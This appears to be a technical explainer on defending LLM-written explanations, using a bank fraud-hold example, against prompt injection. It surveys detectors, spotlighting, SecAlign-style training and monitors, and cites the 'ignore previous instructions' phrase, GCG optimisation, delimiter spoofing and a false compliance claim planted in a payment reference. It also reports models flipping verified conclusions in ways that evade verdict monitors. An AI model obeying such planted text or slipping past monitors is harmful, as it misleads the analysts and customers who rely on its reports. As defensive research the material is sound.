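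**A planted test instruction** is the idea behind DataSentinel, the detector that Liu and colleagues built. It turns the weakness of language models into a measuring device. The program draws a random key of seven characters and tells a separate detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows. Then it appends the record. If the record contains an instruction, the detection model tends to follow that instruction and forgets the key. In symbols, the program flags record x if

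k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

where k is the key, s the test instruction, g the detection model and ‖ the joining of two texts.

An ordinary model is too hard to distract for this to work well, so Liu and colleagues trained theirs to be more gullible. They alternated between two steps. An automatic search looked for strings that would get a planted task past the detector while still steering the model that the detector protects. Then they adjusted the detector to minimise, averaged over the examples,

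−ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x_c)) + β · ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x_t))

Here x_c is an attacked text, x_t is a clean one, and ℓ grows as the output moves away from the key. Minimising the sum trains the detector to repeat the key on clean texts but not on attacked ones, and β sets how much false alarms count relative to misses. Three rounds on 500 news-summary tasks were enough, and took about three hours on one graphics card.

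In the tests reported in its own paper, on seven text tasks such as spam detection and summarisation, DataSentinel flagged at most 1 per cent of the harmless texts for any task and missed at most 7 per cent of the existing attacks. It did much worse on the AgentDojo benchmark, where two studies found opposite faults. Shi and colleagues found that it missed 48.8 per cent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that, when there was no attack, adding DataSentinel cut the share of tasks the model completed from 81.4 to 36.6 per cent, which they attributed to false positives.

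The two findings are very unlikely to describe the same detector in the same set-up. A task involves several retrieved texts, so false alarms add up, but a rate of 0.1 per cent per text is too low to spoil half of the tasks. The teams may have used different versions of the detector or given it the texts in a different form. Either way, a bank cannot use these figures to predict how the detector would perform on its own records.

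**Removal by a second model** returns a cleaned text. PromptArmor, a method by Shi and colleagues that needs no training, prompts an off-the-shelf language model to check whether a record contains a prompt injection and, if so, to copy out the injected passage. Because models often get spaces or punctuation wrong when they copy, PromptArmor searches the record for the same words in the same order, with any characters in between, and deletes the match. With GPT-4.1 as the guard, it missed 0.13 per cent of AgentDojo's attacks, had a false-positive rate of 0.56 per cent and reduced the attack success rate from 54.5 per cent to zero.

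The guard has to be a capable model. GPT-3.5 missed 60.2 per cent of the attacks. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, it missed 15.7 per cent, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.06 to 11.2 per cent. The smallest of three open Qwen3 models flagged 62.6 per cent of the harmless texts when it answered directly, and missed 75.7 per cent of the attacks when it reasoned first. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1. A hospital that may not send its records to an outside supplier can therefore still use the method if it can run a model of that size.

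Later tests of PromptArmor were less favourable. In *Know Thy Enemy*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2026) used ten variants of indirect injection to try to divert small open models from their task. The models resisted in 12.4 per cent of cases without a defence and in 49.8 per cent with PromptArmor. The rate with PromptArmor ranged from 23.9 to 80.2 per cent, depending on how the attacker wrapped the instruction.

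DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, uses a model trained specifically to remove injected instructions. They took about 19,000 examples from a public collection, each with a task and a harmless text, and planted a task from another example into the text in three ways. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reproduce the text without the planted part. The filter also sees the user's task, so it can keep instructions that belong in the text. For structured data, the program filters each value separately and then rebuilds the record, which preserves the format. A bank could therefore filter the payment reference without changing the amounts.

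DataFilter regenerates the record, so it could also change it. Early versions invented endings for truncated texts or repeated themselves endlessly, until Wang and colleagues added training examples and a special end marker to prevent this. An operator can add a simple code check that accepts the filtered text only if it differs from the original by deletions alone. This rules out invented words, but the filter may still delete something important.

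### Comparing the detectors

Wang and colleagues also compared the four methods, with GPT-4o as the protected model. The figures in the attack columns come from InjecAgent, a set of about 1,000 simulated tool results with planted instructions, and those in the last column come from AgentDojo's 97 tasks.

| Defence | Plain order succeeds | Order with an "ignore previous instructions" phrase succeeds | Tasks completed without any attack |
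|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 38.6% | 81.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 33.8% | 0.1% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel | 34.8% | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| PromptArmor | 11.2% | 10.0% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | 2.0% | 0.0% | 79.4% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped nearly every injected instruction that came with the familiar phrase and almost none that came without it, which suggests that it had learned to detect the phrase more than the attack itself. DataFilter did best, but its own developers ran the comparison and had to rebuild PromptArmor, whose code was not public. DataFilter's loss of two percentage points on 97 tasks amounts to about two tasks, which could be chance.

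All of these attacks were fixed in advance. Between them, Nasr et al. and Wang et al. found that attackers who tailor their text to the detector get past all four methods most of the time.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if injected records are rare. Suppose a bank holds 1,000,000 records, of which 100 contain an injected instruction, and its detector has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It catches 95 of the 100. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless records, or 9,999. The share of flags that are right is

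95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94 per cent

An analyst who reviews the flags will find roughly one injection in every 106 flags. After a few days without finding one, most people will start dismissing the warnings.

Explanations suffer too, because each one draws on several records. If an explanation uses ten harmless records and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of them is

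1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

So nearly one explanation in ten would lose a record or arrive late, even without an attack. In practice, the errors will not be independent, because records from the same account resemble each other. The false alarms would be concentrated in fewer explanations, and some customers' records would trigger them repeatedly.

A lower false-positive rate helps more than a higher recall. Shi and colleagues' best reported figures, with GPT-4o as the guard, are a false-positive rate of 0.07 per cent and a recall of 99.77 per cent. At those rates, the bank would get about 700 false alarms, and one flag in eight would be right. But confirming a rate that low takes a large test. Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on 700 harmless texts and got one false positive, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7 per cent. For a million records, that could mean anything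 from a handful of false alarms to about 7,000.

The bank can also raise the share of correct flags by screening fewer texts. If it runs the detector only on fields that outsiders write, and only for accounts on hold, injected text may be far more common among the texts it screens. If one in 100 of those texts contained an injection, about half of the flags from the original detector, with its 1 per cent false-positive rate, would be correct. Nobody has measured the real rate in bank records, so a builder should try several rates in the calculation.

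### What to do with a flagged record

Dropping the whole record is the simplest response and the most dangerous. The explanation loses the amount, the date and other details unrelated to the suspicious text. An account holder who knows that the bank drops flagged records could also type a well-known injection phrase into the reference of the most incriminating transfer to keep it out of the explanation.

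Masking removes only the flagged field. If the reference on a bank transfer is flagged, the model still sees the rest of the transfer, and a fixed note replaces the reference to show that the bank has withheld it. The model loses whatever information the reference contained, which for a payment is usually little. In a patient's chart, the field may be a whole letter, and masking it because one sentence looks like an instruction could hide an allergy. Methods that cut out single passages remove less information in such cases, but a wrongly cut passage is harder to notice than a missing letter.

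The third option is to send the flagged record to a person, who can judge the text in context and may recognise an attempt at manipulation as evidence against its writer. Reviewing the 10,094 flags in the example at two minutes each would take about 336 hours and catch 95 injections.

For the bank, masking is the sensible default, with a visible note in the explanation and a link to the original text. Human review makes sense for the few cases where the masked field could change what the analyst does. The note should appear whether or not anyone reviews the flag, because an analyst who doesn't know that something is missing can't look for it.

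### Why false claims get through

Other detectors besides DataSentinel also tend to miss false claims. Classifiers learn from known attacks, most of which are orders. PromptArmor's guard looks for passages that depart from the user's task. In DataFilter's training data, the text to delete was always an unrelated task, and the filter is instructed to keep content relevant to the user's task. A false sentence about compliance is highly relevant when the task is to explain a hold, so both PromptArmor and DataFilter may let it through.

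Liu and colleagues measured something close to this gap. They distinguish prompt injection, which gives the model a different task, from adversarial examples, which keep the task but cause a wrong result. In one test, the intended and planted tasks were both to judge the sentiment of a text, so the attack did not need to divert the model. DataSentinel missed 87 per cent of texts that an automatic search had tuned to evade it, compared with at most 6 per cent for the other intended tasks. Those texts were not plausible sentences like the payment reference, so the result does not show how often DataSentinel would miss injected claims, but the cause of the failure is the same.

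However much it is trained, a detector that reads only the sentence "compliance has cleared this account" cannot tell whether it is true, because the same sentence may be true of one account and false of another. To tell the two cases apart, a program needs information from outside the text, such as the account's compliance status in the bank's own database or the fact that the account holder wrote the sentence.

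For the reference in the bank example, the steps in this section would have these effects. Nobody has tested the detectors on this sentence, so the last two rows follow from how they work:

| Step | Effect on the false reference |
|---|---|
| Leave the reference text out | The claim never reaches the model |
| Replace the text with one of eight categories | The model receives "other" |
| Apply the analyst's permissions to retrieval | None, because the analyst may see this account |
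| Attach the field's origin | The claim stays, with the account holder named as its writer |
| Normalise the text | None, because the reference uses ordinary visible characters |
| Keyword rules, Prompt Guard 2, DataSentinel | Probably none, because the reference gives no order |
| PromptArmor, DataFilter | Probably none, because the claim fits the task |

Omitting the text or replacing it with a category works by design, but only for the copies that the program identifies. Quotations in earlier alerts must also be omitted or replaced, and the program uses the origin label to do this. A paraphrase in the analyst's note would still reach the model.

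## Separating instructions from records in the prompt and in training

Some untrusted text will reach the model no matter how well the operator cleans the records. The model should treat that text as material to report on, never as instructions to follow. An operator can structure the prompt to encourage this, and a developer can train the model to do it. Both approaches make the model less likely to obey an injected instruction, but neither rules it out.

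### Arranging the prompt

Chat models take a prompt as a list of messages, each with a role. The system role is for the operator's standing instructions, the user role for the request, and the tool role for data a program has fetched. The bank should put its instructions in the system role and the records in the tool role, because OpenAI and Google train their models to give text in the tool role less authority. The bank loses that benefit if it pastes the records into the system message. A system without tools can still use the tool role through a dummy tool that only returns the data, as *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) did to test commercial models.

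The operator can also warn the model not to follow instructions in the records, but a warning alone does little. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, found that it made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. Chang and colleagues later found that four small open models resisted indirect injection no more often with a warning than without one. The warning did help those models resist attempts to extract confidential text such as the system prompt, which they resisted about half the time without it and 83 per cent of the time with it.

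Adding a few examples of how to handle an injected instruction brought the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 5 per cent. Hines and colleagues don't fully trust this result, because they drew the examples and the test attacks from the same set of known tricks.

A third measure is to repeat the task after the records, so that an injected instruction is not the last one the model reads. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues did this in most of their tests on models with tools because it improves security and ordinary performance. Even so, the open model Llama-3.3-70B followed the injected instruction in 14.7 per cent of cases on AgentDojo and 53.8 per cent on InjecAgent. Warnings and repetition are very easy to add, so a builder may as well use both, although neither is a reliable defence.

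### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, use the name spotlighting for methods that change the untrusted text itself to show the model where it came from. The system message explains the change and tells the model to take no orders from text in that form. For a payment reference that reads "Rent for March", the model would receive one of these:

| Form | What the model receives |
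|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Rent for March>>` |
| Marking | `Rent^for^March` |
| Encoding | `UmVudCBmb3IgTWFyY2g=` |

Delimiting shows only where the retrieved text starts and stops. Marking replaces every space in the text with a chosen character, so the sign of its origin appears throughout. Encoding rewrites the text in base64, a standard notation that the model has to decode as it reads.

The original test used 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an order to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them without a defence, the order succeeded in 50 to 60 per cent of cases. Delimiters cut this rate by about half, marking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about a document instead, the rate was 8.0 per cent with marking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. Marking did not lower the model's scores on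 four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them badly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which made decoding mistakes, but hardly at all for GPT-4.

These figures are historical, because the models date from 2023. Hines and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if it took over the entire answer. That criterion is too strict for explanations, since an attacker may want only to soften one sentence in an otherwise accurate text.

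Hines and colleagues assume that an attacker will eventually learn how the system marks its text. An attacker who knows the delimiters can type them into a record to make it appear to end early, so the paper recommends against relying on delimiters. Putting a marker between words fails if the planted text contains no spaces. With some encodings, an attacker can submit scrambled text that the bank's own program turns into a readable instruction. Base64 makes this much harder.

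To make the marker hard to guess, they propose choosing a new random one for every prompt and inserting it at random positions. The chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* is 1/*N*ᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. But the model can still obey instructions in the marked text.

Nobody knew at first why spotlighting worked. Hines and colleagues thought it might push the untrusted text into a different region of the model's internal representation. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later test on Google's Gemini that put a marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. In that test, spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that usually trigger instruction-following, and the summaries stayed mostly as good as before. If this is the mechanism,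 spotlighting should do little against a false claim, because a model that can still summarise the marked reference accurately can also repeat a falsehood in it.

### Training with ranks and reserved separators

Developers teach a model to follow instructions through instruction tuning, which trains it on many examples of instructions with good responses. This also trains the model to follow an instruction wherever it appears. The defences below change the examples so that whether the model should follow an instruction depends on its position.

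Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024. It ranks the system message above the user's message and the user's message above data such as tool results. The model learns to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. OpenAI deployed the method in GPT-4o mini but has not released an implementation, so outsiders can only test the finished model. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini data through a dummy tool and found that it followed instructions to ignore its previous ones in 1 per cent of cases. They could not try automatically optimised attacks, which need access to the model's internals.

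The ranking settles conflicts between instructions, but some injected instructions do not openly conflict with any others. For example, an attacker might write a payment reference saying that any summary should mention how long the customer has been with the bank. A model can follow that instruction and still explain the verdict, but the added sentence makes the account look safer.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines training with a change to the program that builds the prompt. The program separates the instruction from the data with tokens reserved for this purpose. It deletes any text in the data that would turn into one of these tokens, and repeats this until none is left, because removing one separator can join the pieces of another. Ordinary code does this, so an attacker cannot insert a real separator into the data. Whether the model respects the separators depends on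 its training.

For that training, half of the examples stay unchanged. A quarter get an instruction from another example added to the data, and the last quarter get a fake answer followed by such an instruction. The correct response is always the answer to the real instruction.

The attacks in the tests tried to make two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, print a certain word. The strongest hand-written attack imitated the genuine separators. It succeeded in 96 per cent of cases on both models before the defence was applied and in none afterwards. The filter lets through imitations that differ slightly from the genuine separators, but these succeeded in at most 1 per cent of cases, so the training adds protection beyond that of the filter.

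Attacks that adapt to the case did better. In one, a language model writes and revises the planted text for each task. This attack succeeded in 9 per cent of cases on the defended Llama and 36 per cent on Mistral. About two thirds of these texts were closely related to the task. An account holder who guesses that the bank uses a model to explain holds could tailor a reference in the same way.

Another attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters and uses the model's weights to calculate which changes to the string will help the attack. It still succeeded in 58 and 56 per cent of cases. The account holder can't run GCG directly on a model behind a supplier's interface, but can run it on their own computer against any open model the bank is known to use.

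### Preferring the real task

Sizhe Chen led the work on StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign. SecAlign addresses a gap in StruQ's training, which rewards the right answer without penalising the wrong one. This can make the right answer more likely while the attacker's answer remains likely too, because a language model has an enormous number of possible answers. If there were only two, as in a two-category classifier, making one more likely would make the other less likely.

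Each training example for SecAlign therefore has three parts: an input *x* with an injected instruction, an answer *y*₁ to the real task, and an answer *y*₂ to the injected one. Training minimises the preference loss

L = −log σ( β log [π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term rewards the model for making the answer to the real task more likely than it was at the start. The second term, with its minus sign, rewards it for making the answer to the injected task less likely. Comparing both with the frozen copy discourages unnecessary changes, and β, set to 0.1, scales the comparison.

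At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log ½ ≈ 0.69. Suppose training raises the first logarithm to 5 and lowers the second to −15. The difference is then 20, multiplying it by β gives 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the most successful optimised attack worked in 97 per cent of cases without a defence, 45 per cent with StruQ and 8 per cent with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B-Instruct the rates were 89, 27 and 1 per cent. SecAlign stopped every hand-written attack and did not reduce the quality of ordinary answers.

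That last finding did not hold on a larger model and harder tasks. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B, the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed dropped from 59.8 to 6.2 per cent. Because SecAlign's training had always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own request, and often returned nothing.

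Meta-SecAlign corrects this by placing about half of the injected instructions at the beginning. It also takes both training answers from the original model instead of an old collection, so the model does not have to learn another model's style along with the defence. When the answers came from the more capable GPT-5, injected instructions succeeded in 28.5 per cent of InjecAgent cases, compared with 0.5 per cent when they came from the model itself.

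With both changes, the defended Llama-3.3-70B followed planted instructions in 1.9 per cent of AgentDojo cases. Across eight measures of ordinary performance, its largest drop was 2.7 percentage points. Training took seven hours on eight GPUs, and the finished model needs no extra computation per answer.

Two further tests resemble the work of an explanation system. The first used 11,000 news articles, each with two to ten instructions planted in the middle of the text. The attacks' success rate fell from 52.9 per cent on the original model to zero on the defended one. In the second, the model had to rephrase sentences that were themselves instructions, without following them. The defended model did this correctly in 78.9 per cent of cases and the original in 19.8 per cent. An explanation system needs the same ability when it has to report a suspicious instruction in a record.

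### Reasoning about each instruction

InstruCoT, which Chang and colleagues published in January 2026, trains the model to write an analysis before it answers. The analysis lists every instruction in the input, labels whether each one violates the system prompt, and identifies which ones the model will follow. Its training data also place injected instructions in more positions than Meta-SecAlign's do, including in the user's message.

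Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters resisted indirect injection in 93.4 per cent of cases when trained to write an analysis before answering, compared with 85.9 per cent with Meta-SecAlign and 60.1 per cent when trained on the same kinds of attack without the analysis. The advantage over Meta-SecAlign was largest when the planted text moved gradually from the record's topic to the injected instruction, where the rates were 87.7 and 71.0 per cent. Ordinary answers did not get worse, but each one takes longer because the model has to write the analysis first. An operator would also have to remove the analysis before showing the explanation to the reader, but could keep it as a log.

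The table gives the success rates of attacks with and without each defense. The last column shows how often a judging model preferred the tested model's answers to those of a reference model. The tests differ between methods, so the table does not rank them.

| Method and model | Fixed attacks | GCG or the strongest optimised attack | Ordinary answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama-7B | 96% → 1% | 97% → 58% | 67.2% → 67.6% |
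| StruQ, Mistral-7B | 96% → 2% | 99% → 56% | 80.0% → 78.7% |
| SecAlign, Llama3-8B-Instruct | over 50% → 0% | 97% → 8% | No loss |
| Meta-SecAlign, Llama-3.3-70B | 95.7% → 0.5% | 98.1% → 47.1% | 44.2% → 44.7% |
| InstruCoT, four 7–8B models | 87.6% → 6.6% | Not part of the comparison | No loss |

### What developers report for current models

Most operators rent a commercial model and depend on its developer to train it against prompt injection. The most detailed public figures come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, which Anthropic used to test its Claude Opus 5. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios that involve coding, tools and graphical interfaces. According to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), an attacker had a 0.2 per cent chance of succeeding against Opus 5 in one attempt and a 2.0 per cent chance in 15.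 Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance in 15 attempts was 20.0 per cent. Anthropic published the comparison, in which its own model came first.

If each attempt had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one of fifteen would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. The lower figure of 2.0 per cent suggests that the successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, where repeated attempts would succeed more often than the average indicates.

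Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test it reports. The cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Most of Haiku's remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces, which an explanation system doesn't do. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI scored its own GPT-6 Sol at 97.13 per cent on indirect injection and 99.99 per cent on direct injection. If that score is the share of attacks resisted, about three in every hundred indirect attacks succeeded.

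A developer's best figure may also reflect protections that an explanation system lacks. In a browser test with 129 scenarios, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7 per cent of cases without added safeguards and in none with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One safeguard scans incoming text, and the other blocks dangerous actions. A model that only writes has no dangerous actions to block, so the bank should not expect the same result. Finding no successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

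A model can also look safer in tests with tools than it is when writing text. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested several commercial models on AgentDojo, where the attacker tries to trigger a tool call, and on SEP, a set of 9,100 text tasks with a different instruction planted in each. An attack on SEP succeeds if the answer contains a word that indicates the model followed the planted instruction.

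| Model | Planted tool call succeeds (AgentDojo) | Planted text instruction succeeds (SEP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 | 0.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.3% | 74.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.9% | 4.0% |

These commercial models are no longer the newest, and SEP favours the attacker by counting a success if any of six versions of the attack works. Still, SEP is closer than tool tests to the situation of an explanation system, where an attack does all its damage by adding or altering a sentence. A developer of another kind of system might see little harm in a model that answers an extra question it finds in a document. A bank that chooses a model for explanations by its score on tool tests may be relying on the wrong test, and should ask the supplier for results from tests on documents.

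### Why a low rate is not a limit

Training reduces how often the model obeys, averaged over the attacks in the training set. For planted texts *a*, it makes the average of P(obey | *a*) small. A guarantee would have to limit

max P(obey | *a*) over all possible *a*

which is the success rate of the best text that anyone could write. A low average does not limit this maximum, because a single untested text can have a high success rate without affecting the average.

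Developers of image classifiers try to find the worst input at every training step. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues used simple fixed attacks for SecAlign instead, because such a search takes over 30 minutes per example on a language model. At that speed, one pass through Meta-SecAlign's 19,157 training examples would take more than a year on a single machine, and the developers would have to repeat the search as the model changed. Testing cannot cover every text either, because there are about 10²⁵⁸ possible 140-character payment references using 70 different characters.

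Published attack success rates against SecAlign vary widely. In the first paper, optimised attacks succeeded in 8 per cent of cases on Llama3-8B-Instruct. In the Meta-SecAlign tests, GCG succeeded against SecAlign in 28.8 per cent of cases on the related Llama-3.1-8B and 53.8 per cent on the 70-billion-parameter model. The models and test conditions differed between the papers, and an operator's will differ again, so the published rates may not match what the operator sees. Chen and colleagues also say that Meta-SecAlign remains vulnerable to newer adaptive attacks, including the search by Nasr and colleagues and the method in *PISmith*.

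They say they did not test attacks that spread instructions over several records, which an account holder with 14 transfers can easily attempt. They also say they assume that the system knows which parts of the prompt to trust. If an analyst's note quotes the customer and the bank wrongly marks the note as trusted, the training helps the attacker.

### Orders and false claims

There is little reason to expect that training a model to resist injected instructions will make it doubt a false statement, such as the one in the payment reference. Meta-SecAlign's preferred training answers are those the original model gave when it took the clean data at face value, so they could have repeated any falsehood in that data. InstruCoT trains the model to list and judge instructions, and a plain statement would not normally appear on the list.

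Training a model to ignore orders in records might also make it more cautious about the records' other statements, because it has to register that the text comes from a less trusted source. The success rates above don't test this, because the attacks they measure order the model to print a word, answer another question or call a tool. Meta-SecAlign's performance on ordinary tasks is nearly unchanged, which suggests that the model still relies on its data about as much as it did before the training. Training is more likely to help with claims that a model might otherwise read as orders.

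A builder can test whether training made Meta-SecAlign-70B more sceptical of claims in records than Llama-3.3-70B, because the weights of both models are public. The builder would have both models explain the same cases, with and without a false claim in one field, and count how often each presents the claim as established. If the rates are similar, the training has not had this effect.

Specific directions in the prompt can address false claims more directly than a general warning. The bank can show the model each field's origin label, tell it to attribute anything in a payment reference to the person who wrote it, and tell it to take the compliance status only from the bank's own database. The model may still not follow these directions.

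## Designs in which injected text cannot change the conclusion

Better prompts and training lower the odds that an injected instruction succeeds. An operator can get a firmer guarantee by having ordinary code, instead of the language model, state the conclusion. In the bank case, the fraud model and the rule have returned "hold" before the language model starts, so code can print that word whatever the language model writes. This enforces only the part of the explanation that the code prints, so the design of the rest still matters.

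### A correct verdict with a false conclusion

*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studies enforcement where the verdict is about as reliable as a verdict can be. The system uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. To check that a machine never enters a forbidden state, engineers can write a formula that describes a way into that state. The safety property fails if the formula is satisfiable, because such a way exists, and holds if it is unsatisfiable. A separate program checks the solver's answer, and a language model explains it to the user.

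Three parts of this process need separate names:

- The verdict, *v*, is the solver's checked answer.
- The restated verdict, *v̂*, is the answer that the explanation attributes to the solver.
- The narrated conclusion, *ê*, is what the explanation tells the user about the property.

A fixed rule, ρ, turns the verdict *v* into the right conclusion, which is "holds" if *v* is unsatisfiable and "fails" if *v* is satisfiable. An explanation is faithful if the conclusion it states, *ê*, equals ρ(*v*).

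In a stealthy flip, only *ê* is wrong, while in what Huang and Deng call a compliant failure, both *ê* and *v̂* are wrong. A lay reader could easily miss a stealthy flip about a formula, because "unsatisfiable" sounds like bad news but means the property holds. A bank analyst is more likely to notice the word "hold" above an argument for releasing the money.

### Three monitors and one enforcer

A monitor is a program that compares parts of this process and raises an alarm if they disagree. Huang and Deng analyse three. The table shows how each would treat the bank's explanation when the verdict is "hold":

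| Explanation | Verdict monitor: does *v̂* match *v*? | Consistency monitor: does *ê* match ρ(*v̂*)? | Conclusion monitor: does *ê* match ρ(*v*)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: reports "hold" and supports it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stealthy flip: reports "hold" but argues for release | Pass | Alarm | Alarm |
| Compliant failure: reports "release" and argues for it | Alarm | Pass | Alarm |

The verdict monitor is the easiest to build, since its code only has to find the word "hold" in the text. However it is tuned, it passes every stealthy flip, because a stealthy flip gives it the same two inputs as a faithful explanation. The consistency monitor misses every compliant failure because the true verdict is not one of its inputs. Running both monitors catches all flips when there are only two possible verdicts, since *v̂* = *v* and *ê* = ρ(*v̂*) together imply *ê* = ρ(*v*).

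The conclusion monitor has to compute ρ(*v*) before it can compare anything with it. Code that can compute the right conclusion can also print it, and Huang and Deng prove that a perfect monitor exists exactly when a perfect enforcer does. If code prints ρ(*v*), then

P(printed conclusion ≠ ρ(*v*)) = 0

for every text that anyone could plant, because nothing the model writes enters the calculation. Training could not provide such a limit. The zero is a proved result rather than a measured one. It assumes that the solver is right, that the formula captures the user's question, and that the attacker cannot alter the solver, the checker or the code.

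### How often the models flipped the conclusion

To measure what happens without enforcement, Huang and Deng generated formulas with 8 or 10 variables, small enough to confirm an "unsatisfiable" verdict by trying every combination of values. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters explained the verdicts. Each explanation had to end with one labelled line for the verdict and another for the conclusion.

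Two of the four injection templates placed the planted text inside the formula, and the other two placed it in a note beside the result. Each location had one blunt wording and one subtler wording. Each template was run 24 times on each model. In neutral runs without planted text, four models made no errors and Llama-3.1-8B flipped 4 conclusions out of 240. With planted text, the five models together flipped 295 conclusions out of 480.

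| Model | Conclusions flipped, ordinary prompt | Conclusions flipped, hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

Huang and Deng hardened the prompt by telling the model that the formula and notes were untrusted and that nothing in them could override the verdict. They also wrote two adaptive templates to counter this warning. The first succeeded in 43 per cent of cases against the hardened prompt and 64 per cent without it, and the second in 22 per cent and 75 per cent.

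A model's resistance to false claims from the user did not predict its resistance to text planted in a record. In a separate test, the user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand. Llama-3.1-8B then contradicted the verified verdict in 62 per cent of cases, while gpt-oss-20B never did, although it was the model most often misled by planted text.

Hardening the prompt cut stealthy flips from about 168 to 36 and compliant failures from about 127 to 32, removing roughly three quarters or more of each. Huang and Deng's own counts contradict their conclusion that hardening mainly removes compliant failures and barely helps against stealthy flips. But stealthy flips still made up 53 per cent of all flips with the hardened prompt, compared with 57 per cent with the ordinary one. A verdict monitor added to the hardened prompt would still have passed about 36 of the remaining 68 flips.

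They also argue that the models did more than obey orders, because the most successful template, at 71 per cent, was one they describe as containing no command. But that template politely asks the model to word the summary in a certain way. Another template, which is closer to the false payment reference, gives no order and only claims that a software fault mislabelled the result. It succeeded in 47 per cent of cases with the ordinary prompt, the lowest rate of the four templates, and in 14 per cent with the hardened prompt. Its success rate with the ordinary prompt ranged from 4 per cent on Qwen to 88 per cent on gpt-oss. So an injected claim can reverse a conclusion even when the correct verdict is in the same prompt, but how often it does so depends heavily on the model.

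Huang and Deng tested no frontier model, and a current commercial model may do better. The trials in each cell also repeated one planted sentence with different formulas, so they give little evidence about other wordings. Even for that sentence, Qwen's zero flips in 24 trials on one template are compatible with a true flip rate of up to about 12 per cent.

### What enforcement leaves open

A bank can meet the assumptions only in part, because a fraud model is not a solver and a score of 0.91 does not prove fraud. Code can truthfully print that the bank's system has put the account on hold, even if the hold turns out to be a mistake. But the analyst still has to decide whether to release the money, so the code should print the status without a recommendation. A recommendation would present the fraud model's errors as certainties.

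Monitoring is also harder than enforcement when the explanation is ordinary prose. In the experiment, the program read the conclusion from a labelled last line, but prose may spread the conclusion over several sentences or hint at it by calling the hold "precautionary". A monitor then needs a second language model to identify the conclusion, and any misreading lets a flip through or raises a false alarm. Monitors and enforcers are therefore equivalent in the proof but not in practice. An enforcer doesn't have to interpret the prose if it prints the conclusion in a separate field instead of trying to find and replace the model's sentence.

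The prose is also where enforcement is weakest. Suppose the code prints "Hold" and the model writes underneath that compliance has cleared the account and that the transfers look like rent. By Huang and Deng's measure, the flip rate is zero because the printed conclusion is correct, but the analyst still reads a correct verdict followed by an argument against it, as in a stealthy flip. To prevent this, the builder has to restrict the text around the verdict too, either by removing the model's prose or by controlling what the writing model can read. Alternatively, the builder can let the model write freely and test its statements afterwards with a grounding check, which can make mistakes.

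### Fixed templates with slots

A template removes the language model from the live system altogether:

1. Developers write sentences with gaps, such as "The account made [number] transfers in [number] hours, totalling [amount] euros."
2. A rule selects the sentences that apply, using only trusted fields.
3. Code fills each gap with a number, a date or a word from a fixed list.
4. Code prints the result.

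Someone still has to write and maintain a sentence for every reason the system can give. The text will be repetitive and can't describe a pattern nobody foresaw. A language model can help draft the sentences before launch, when people can review each one and no attacker's text is present.

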